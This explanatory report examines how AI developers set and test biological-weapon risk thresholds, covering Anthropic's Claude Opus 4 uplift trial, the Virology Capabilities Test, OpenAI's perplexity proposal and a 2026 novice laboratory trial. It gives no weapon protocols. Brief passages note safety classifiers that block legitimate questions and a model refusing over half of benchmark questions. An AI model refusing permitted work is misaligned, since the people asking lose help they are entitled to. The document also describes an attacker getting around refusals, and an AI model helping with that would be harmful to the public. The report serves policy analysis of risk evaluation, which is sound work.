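A rolling baseline, which compares each year with the one before, would miss a steady acceleration. Suppose progress, measured in tenfold increases of effective compute, speeds up by 30% every year. After three years, the pace is more than double the starting pace (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), but it is never double the previous year's pace.

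The past is also easier to measure here, because records exist of how much computation companies used to train their models, while no comparable records exist for novices attempting dangerous biology. The cause of a speed-up is still hard to identify. Effective compute could grow a thousandfold in a year partly because companies spent much more money, so the growth alone would not show that a model had caused the speed-up.

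### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to OpenAI's models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties published in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

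OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording still applies, including the 2021 baseline. It is not known whether the new version will keep that baseline, which may already matter less. If OpenAI treats all its leading models as High in biology, the comparison with 2021 can affect only how it classifies smaller ones, and the next decision about a leading model is whether it has reached Critical, which has no baseline year.

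In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different set of thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which could rise as people become more capable. Perplexity needs no baseline, but a limit tied to human ability has a baseline that changes over time. If people become more capable by using AI, each generation of models could raise the limit for the next.

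## How much uplift counts as significant: Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

OpenAI finished its GPT-4 trial without knowing how large a gain would be worrying. Sixteen months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The card gives one uplift ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable and a higher one that it considered alarming. Opus 4's ratio was slightly below the acceptable one, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway.

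Few companies were running such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently leaves out trials of older models, such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and Meta's of Llama 3.

### The trial and its scores

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that recruit people to train and test AI models. The control group had only "basic internet resources". The other groups also had a version of Claude with extended reasoning and a research tool but without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the main steps.

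| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Sonnet 4 is a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 in the previous round of testing, after Deloitte regraded the results with an updated rubric.

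Every participant made at least one critical error, including those with Opus 4. If success means a plan with no critical errors, the success rate was zero in every group. The 2.53 ratio therefore compares how much of the rubric participants completed, not their chance of success.

Anthropic does not say what the figures after the ± signs represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95% confidence intervals for the averages, the ratio's interval is about 1.4 to 4.4.

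Anthropic also does not say whether the control group could use other companies' chatbots or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude, and either could have changed the ratio.

### From a ratio to a level of risk

Anthropic's analysis of possible attacks indicated that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not classify ratios between 2.8 and 5. Raw uplift is presumably the difference between the two scores, so 0.8 would mean 80 percentage points.

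A ratio can stand for risk because of a simple relation:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

If the model changes only the chance of success, a ratio of 5 means five times the expected harm. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm without the model. If people of this kind have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out an attack, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. If it is already 1 in 100, it rises to 1 in 20. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to translate test results into real-world risk, but the system card includes neither that model nor a baseline probability, so outsiders cannot check why the acceptable ratio is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

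A model could also increase the number of people who try. In its policy, Anthropic justified the CBRN-3 threshold partly by the worry that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, which the trial couldn't measure.

Anthropic regards a written plan as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It used a similar ratio for the written test to be conservative, presumably because a model should help less in a laboratory than on paper. That is plausible for the difference between the groups but less clear for the ratio. If the scores of 25% and 63% were the chances of producing a good plan, and someone with a good plan had a 1 in 10 chance of completing the laboratory work with or without the model, the overall chances of success would be 2.5% and 6.3%. The difference would fall from 38 points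 to 3.8, but the ratio would still be about 2.5. If the model also doubled the chance of completing the laboratory work, the ratio would rise to about 5.

So the practical difficulty of making a weapon is a good reason to think the total risk is low, but not by itself a reason to expect a lower ratio.

### When the alarm cannot go off

The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 (1 ÷ 0.25) and the difference 75 points. No model could have reached the alarming ratio of 5 in this trial, or met the alternative criterion of an 80-point difference. Either criterion can be met only if the control group scores 20% or less.

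The table shows how the verdict on Opus 4 would change with the control group's score, if the people using the model still scored 63%.

| Control group's score | Largest possible ratio | Ratio for Opus 4 | Verdict by Anthropic's ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 6.3 | Significant additional risk |
| 20% | 5 | 3.2 | None stated |
| 25% (actual) | 4 | 2.5 | Acceptable |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.6 | Acceptable |
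| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | Acceptable |

If the control group scores above about 36%, any model counts as "acceptable", because even perfect plans would give a ratio below 2.8.

Opus 4 would have exceeded 2.8 if the control group had averaged less than 22.5%. One of its nine members scoring about 23 points lower would have been enough.

The rubric also affects the ratio, because points that everyone earns lower it and make the model look safer. Suppose 20 of the 100 points were for easy steps that everyone gets right. Without those points, the control group would have 5 of the remaining 80 (6%) and the Opus 4 group would have 43 (54%), a ratio of 8.6 for the same plans.

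A tester can avoid the ceiling by making the task harder, so that the control group scores close to zero, at the cost of needing a larger trial. Another option is the odds ratio, which medical researchers often use. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio compares them between groups:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The odds ratio has no upper limit, whatever the baseline. It is about 5.1 for the Opus 4 trial and about 2.2 for Sonnet 4. The 5.1 is not comparable with the plain ratio of 5 that Anthropic considers alarming, because an odds ratio is always larger than the plain ratio when the model helps. An odds ratio would need its own threshold. It is also harder to translate into risk, since five times the odds does not mean five times as many successful attacks.

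### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, for a model that crosses CBRN-3. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, so the result alone did not require them. Anthropic nevertheless judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It did not state in advance how close to 2.8 a result had to be for that judgment to apply.

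Anthropic distinguishes between tests that can rule a model out, by showing that it falls below a threshold, and tests that can rule it in, by showing that it has crossed one. Uplift trials usually serve to rule models in, but here Anthropic used one to try to rule ASL-3 out. That requires evidence that the true ratio is probably below the threshold, not just that the measured average is. For Opus 4, the threshold of 2.8 lies inside the confidence interval on either reading of the ± figures, so the decision not to rule out ASL-3 was statistically sound, though Anthropic did not argue it that way.

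Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar and released it with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but the same reasoning makes that conclusion less certain. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio of 1.70 has an upper limit of about 2.6 if the ± figures are standard deviations, or about 3.0 if they are confidence intervals. The participants also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

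Other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The virology tasks required the model to plan the laboratory work for a complex process without human help. Opus 4 passed the upper limit on one of them. On the knowledge questions it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Sonnet 4 was above the lower limit on both virology tasks, so they did not rule out ASL-3 for it either. Anthropic relied on Sonnet 4 scoring below the upper limit and on the opinion of Deloitte specialists who had questioned both models.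 The specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and that Sonnet 4 did not improve enough to increase harm.

These sources of evidence are less independent than they appear. Deloitte graded the uplift trial, questioned the models, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its staff were wrong about which steps matter most, the error could have affected all four. Almost all the evidence concerned biology, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. It relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological tests, and it does not publish the results.

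The results for Opus 4 were only one reason for the safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get stronger protection whether or not tests had shown a need for it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice at running them. It also found that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

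Anthropic's policy allowed this, since the company has to treat a model as over a threshold until it can show otherwise. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. Under this wording, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 safeguards for years without deciding whether a model gives significant uplift.

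Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises the question of whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. The tests support the claim that Anthropic could not rule out significant uplift. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and the tests don't support that stronger claim.

A false alarm would have had fairly minor consequences. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. They use some extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. In its announcement, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It has kept them, and in 2026 it wrote that it had been working to improve them since their introduction.

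### Adjectives in place of numbers

Anthropic's use of ratios is unusual because company frameworks mostly describe the uplift that matters with an adjective. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare safety standards between companies. In May 2025, it suggested that the industry agree on what "significant" uplift means, and listed a precise definition among the open questions.

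Microsoft's framework, as the Forum quotes it, relies heavily on qualifiers to separate its levels. A model is at the medium level if it gives "some assistance" to an expert developing a known weapon, at the high level if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person developing the same weapon, and at the critical level if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. The type of person also changes at each level, which helps distinguish the levels, but two testers could agree on every trial result and still disagree on whether the help was "some" or "meaningful".

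*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether they set measurable thresholds. Eight scored 10% or less on that criterion, meaning they barely acknowledged the subject. SaferAI argues that numerical thresholds make companies more accountable. If a company promises to act on "meaningful uplift" without defining it, outsiders can't predict what it will do or tell afterwards whether it kept the promise. A stated limit also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards.

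SaferAI scored only the frameworks themselves, so Anthropic's ratios of 2.8 and 5 did not count. This matters because Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the ratios appear only in the system card, so the policy does not require the company to use them for its next model.

### Would a number be falsely precise?

The main objection to numerical thresholds is that nobody knows enough to choose them. For example, the first version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold safety buffer, but Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because it judged the science of testing too immature to predict the right size. At the same time, it stopped fixing its tests in advance because predefined tests might miss new risks or set off needless alarms. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one.

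The Forum recommends judging several kinds of evidence together, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed ratio could give one trial too much weight. SaferAI acknowledges some of this difficulty, suggesting that companies score poorly on analysing risk partly because the necessary methods may not exist yet.

The Opus 4 trial gives the objection some support. A different rubric or one weaker participant in the control group could have pushed the uplift figure from 2.53 past 2.8, so it would be a mistake to treat 2.8 as the point where danger begins.

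However, a threshold can be useful without marking such a point. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour gives drivers a clear rule and lets others check whether they followed it, even though driving at 51 is not necessarily dangerous. Similarly, because Anthropic published its numbers, readers can see that its alarming ratio was impossible to reach with that control group, and that the company acted more cautiously than its acceptable ratio required. Readers could not have seen either if Anthropic had only used the word "significant".

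A company could also set the method in its policy and choose the threshold separately for each trial. It could commit to specifying what the control group may use, choosing a measure whose maximum does not depend on the control group's score, and treating a model as below the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below it. With a threshold of 2.8, the confidence interval rule would have led to the same decision Anthropic made on Opus 4, but the decision on Sonnet 4 would depend on what the ± figures mean.

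## Comparison with human experts: the Virology Capabilities Test

Giving the model hard questions and comparing its score with human experts' scores is cheaper than running an uplift trial. The best-known test of this kind in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety.

### How SecureBio built the test

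SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers pass on in person and seldom write down. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the organization recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research (the average was almost six years), and that 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image.

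The questions cover virology methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

In the standard format, each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. If a question has five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. A person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

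The human experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. They could use the internet, as Epoch AI notes, and SecureBio gave each of them only questions from the areas in which they said they were most expert. The average is low partly because the correct answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often disagree with such a consensus. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contains the views of many experts.

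### The scores so far

| Model | VCT score | Experts it outscored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | all |

The first three scores come from SecureBio's original results. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 is from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a compilation of test results. The last two are from SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models before their release in 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the latest score on the full test.

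The last column is the fairer comparison with people. A model's overall score covers all 322 questions, but each expert answered only a selection, so SecureBio also compared the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered.

Later scores are harder to compare with earlier ones because SecureBio has revised the test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the July 2026 version has 279 questions and an expert average of 21.1%. Beam scored 52% on the 107 questions without images, which is not comparable with 52% on the full original test.

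### Which experts, and how hard they tried

The date on which AI became "better than experts" depends on whether the baseline is the median expert or the best one. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to beat every expert, and GPT-5.5 was the second, in April 2026. A threshold set at the median expert would have required stronger safeguards in February 2024, about 15 months before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, while one set at the best expert would not have required them until 2026.

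How a tester recruits and pays experts can also change the result. Heads of laboratories would probably do better than recent graduates, and people who choose their own areas of expertise may overestimate themselves. A bonus for each correct answer would give experts more reason than a flat fee to spend half an hour on a difficult question. SecureBio's announcement does not mention what it paid the virologists or how long they had.

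The all-or-nothing scoring makes the experts' average sensitive to how hard they try. If every question had five statements and better-paid experts judged 85% of them correctly instead of 74%, their average would double to about 44%, the same as o3's score. The scoring also exaggerates the gap between models and people. GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% is about 2.4 times the experts' average, but on the same assumption it corresponds to judging 88% of statements correctly, which is 1.2 times the experts' 74%.

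Experts who answer few questions make the comparison less reliable. On another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one who had answered only two questions. Someone can get two questions right by luck, so if a rule requires a model to beat every expert, the result could depend on whoever answered the fewest questions.

Reports often treat the expert score as exact. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the human expert score on SecureBio's molecular biology test as 33.0% ± 0.0, which omits the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. Meta describes its Code World Model as "in line with human experts" on the test. That is reassuring if the worry is a model that surpasses experts, but much less so if the worry is a novice who gains access to expert advice.

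### Why beating experts is not uplift

A VCT score does not measure how well a novice does with or without the model. The invented cases below show how comparing a model with experts can give a different result from the 10-point margin used earlier. Experts score 22% in every case.

| Case | Model alone | Novice without the model | Novice with the model | Better than experts? | Gain of 10 points? |
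| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 2% | 40% | yes | yes |
| B | 50% | 2% | 5% | yes | no |
| C | 50% | 40% | 42% | yes | no |
| D | 15% | 1% | 13% | no | yes |

In case B, the novice can't describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. In case C, novices already have another chatbot that is nearly as good. Case D is the one a threshold based on experts would miss, because a model can be worse than an expert and still far better than anything a novice has.

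Outperforming experts on the VCT does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. SecureBio points out that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", since virologists use all of the tested methods every day for beneficial research. The expert baseline also changes if SecureBio recruits a different panel, even with the same questions and model.

An expert-level score would imply dangerous help only if several conditions held. One is that the questions cover the problems that stop novices from making a weapon. The VCT meets this condition fairly well, and Epoch AI considers it much more informative about biological risk than two other common tests, which rely on published protocols or textbook-style knowledge. But an attacker who lacks a laboratory or materials needs more than advice on failed experiments.

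The novice would also need to have no other source of the same help. SecureBio's web-search filter is good evidence of this because it removed the questions that non-experts could answer online, in effect building in an internet baseline. The filter doesn't cover other chatbots, so it does not exclude case C.

The novice must also be able to ask the right question and follow the answer. One objection is that someone who can describe a failed virology experiment in detail already has considerable expertise. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the test's questions begin. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the chances of misuse have stayed low because few people have had the training and access needed to work with dangerous pathogens, and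 that widely available models could give those skills to amateurs.

Only a trial with novices can show whether good advice leads to results in the laboratory. The effect of a given score depends heavily on how often a person can try again. Suppose a project runs into five problems and the model has a 54% chance of solving each. If one wrong answer ends the project, the chance of getting through all five is about 5%. If the person can ask three times about each problem and the attempts are independent, the chance is about 60%. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model may repeat its mistake, so the true figure could be anywhere between 5% and 60%.

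A VCT score alone does not show how much a model would help novices or experienced people. In SecureBio's assessment, GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the VCT but tended to hold back practical detail in open-ended conversations. SecureBio judged that this probably limited the help to novices, while experienced people might still benefit from the model's research ideas.

### Why developers use such tests anyway

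Expert comparisons are quick. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week in April 2026, and in that time it ran the VCT at least ten times, along with several other tests. Evaluators can also give each new model the same questions. Epoch AI considers benchmarks, which are tests with automatic marking, the only type of evaluation that is easy to compare numerically over time and between companies. For the Beam report, the developers gave 13 models the same molecular biology questions, whereas running 13 trials would hardly be practical.

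Epoch AI argues that a low score on the VCT is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". The test was therefore most useful when models were still worse than experts. Now that the leading models beat every expert, it can provide evidence of low risk only for weaker ones.

Even a low score can mislead if the model refuses to answer some questions. The Beam report counts any refusal on these tests as a wrong answer. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore understates how capable the model would be for an attacker who got around the refusals.

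The expert average of 22.1% also affects when people think the test has stopped being useful. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card described the VCT as saturated because models had passed that average. Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Scores could still distinguish one model from another, although comparing models with the average expert no longer did. The highest achievable score is unknown. SecureBio found a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and as models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

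### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first is the limit, already mentioned, on how far AI may surpass human abilities. This limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, for these thresholds.

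A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's values the week before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the values use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.70 would give it about 50%.

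Like a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would be a fixed level that doesn't specify a dangerous ability. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity values, and that OpenAI doesn't know what will appear next. A limit of 0.70 could therefore stop development before or after a dangerous ability appears.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own list of its weaknesses, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During those years, OpenAI's models went from matching the median expert on the VCT to beating 94% of experts, and a perplexity limit would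 have registered almost none of that progress.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 40%, so its log-perplexity is 0.92. Another ranks the correct token first 80% of the time, with a probability of 95%, and gives it only 5% the rest of the time. The second model has a lower log-perplexity, 0.64, although it is wrong more often.

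The values also depend on the test text, and companies test on different data. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's values come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A common limit would need a shared set of texts that no company had trained on. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

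Altman and Brockman don't explain how a perplexity value would translate into a distance above human ability, so the two principles are not yet connected. They suggest basing the criteria for passing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Monitorability is closer to the human-relative principle than perplexity is, because it depends on what human supervisors can understand.

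Comparing a model directly with people makes more sense for Altman and Brockman's proposal than for the VCT. They worry about a system that its human supervisors can't understand or control, so the supervisors' ability is part of the risk. But the proposal does not specify which people count, and the VCT shows why that matters. GPT-5.5 beat every virologist individually, but the answer key was the agreed judgement of several virologists, so the test cannot show whether a model is better than experts working together. AI companies supervise their models with teams, who also use AI tools, and a limit based on what one unaided person can do would be far stricter than one based on what such a team can do.

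## Comparison in a real laboratory: the 2026 randomised trial of novices

By mid-2025 the leading models beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions, but nobody had run a large trial of whether they help an untrained person do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran one that summer and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure.

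### Eight weeks at the bench

The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the safety classifiers off.

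The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but use harmless materials. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they picked their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

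| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (points) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
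| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Some of the percentages are calculated from the published differences and ratios. None of the differences is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells is close (p = 0.059).

Because so few people succeeded, the researchers later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible each size of effect is. The model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks in the table only by coincidence.

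The 1.42 applies to one task, not to the whole process. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If each task had a ratio of 1.42 and success at one did not affect the others, the combined ratio would be about 2.9. The estimate is probably lower in part because AI did not help with assembling DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

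### Too few successes to measure a ratio

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, leaving too few successes to compare. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Biologists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had forecast 12% and 27%. Only 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) completed them.

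With counts this small, a few people can change the result. If three fewer people in the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 2 instead of 0.79. Since five people in the internet group succeeded, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for a statistically significant gain. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

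A harder task would have told them even less. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with the internet and 1 in 100 with AI, a tenfold uplift. In a trial of this size:

- About 43% of the time nobody in either group would succeed, so the ratio would be 0 ÷ 0.
- About half the time at least one person with AI and nobody without it would succeed, so the ratio would be infinite.
- The result would reach statistical significance roughly once in 1,000 trials.

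A result of zero successes in both groups is therefore consistent with no uplift and with a very large uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new ability, but here it would also depend on whether a single participant got lucky. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had the opposite problem, because its control group scored too high for the ratio to reach 5. In the laboratory trial the ratio could in principle have reached 15, but there were too few successes to measure it well.

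When too few participants finish a task to compare groups, researchers can compare the intermediate steps they completed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. This suggests that more of the AI group might have finished with more time. However, weapons thresholds usually concern the finished product, and none of the company wordings specifies how much to count the extra progress of someone who still fails.

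Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% statistical power. By that standard, the laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold gain, from 6.6% to 33%, but would have needed about 530 people per group to detect a doubling.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a gain, not to show that any gain was small. By a rough calculation, their main result would pass an equivalence test with an upper limit of 2.8 or 5, but narrowly fail one with an upper limit of 2.

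### What each kind of threshold would conclude

The table below applies the invented thresholds from the first section and Anthropic's two ratios to the trial. Anthropic set its ratios for written plans, so using them here is only an illustration.

| Threshold | All three core tasks | Growing cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success with AI | Not crossed | Crossed, but also without AI |
| Gain of 10 points | Not crossed (interval −9.9 to +6.9) | Crossed on average (interval −1.8 to +28.1) |
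| Doubling | Not crossed, but not ruled out | Not crossed |
| Ratio above 2.8 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Ratio of 5 | Not crossed | Impossible to reach |

The verdicts on the core tasks are the same, but the evidence for some is stronger. The trial rules out a 10-point gain but not a doubling, because a difference can be estimated more precisely than a ratio when both rates are low. The verdict on the absolute threshold is the most secure, because 5.2% is far below 50%.

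The thresholds give conflicting results for growing cells, as they did for Task B in the first section. Two are crossed, but the people with AI did only 1.25 times as well as those without it. A weapons threshold concerns a whole process, so the core tasks are the better match, but even they leave a lot out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA task and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

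The same models do cross a threshold set at the level of human experts. The AI group had o3, which outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Claude Opus 4, which had an uplift ratio of 2.53 in Anthropic's trial with written plans. The laboratory result does not show that Anthropic was wrong to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, because the trial had not begun and Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out significant uplift.

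### What "internet only" allowed

The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get personal help. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. These restrictions created a pre-AI baseline close to the one in OpenAI's 2021 wording, though the participants searched the web of 2025.

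The firewalls could not stop members of the internet group from using a chatbot at home, which could have contaminated the comparison. Hong and colleagues forbade the internet group to use AI at any time and forbade everyone to study the tasks outside the sessions. When they asked the internet group afterwards, two people admitted using AI once, two admitted using it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer.

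Leaving out the four participants who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions, but it might have mattered if any of the five who succeeded in the internet group had secretly used it. If two of them succeeded because of AI, the group's true count would be three and the ratio about 1.3. There is no sign that this happened, and the result would still not be significant.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of any one model. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. This is realistic, since an attacker would do the same, but company thresholds apply to one model at a time. It also can't show what a new model adds to those already available, because the control group had no models.

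### How well the novices used the models

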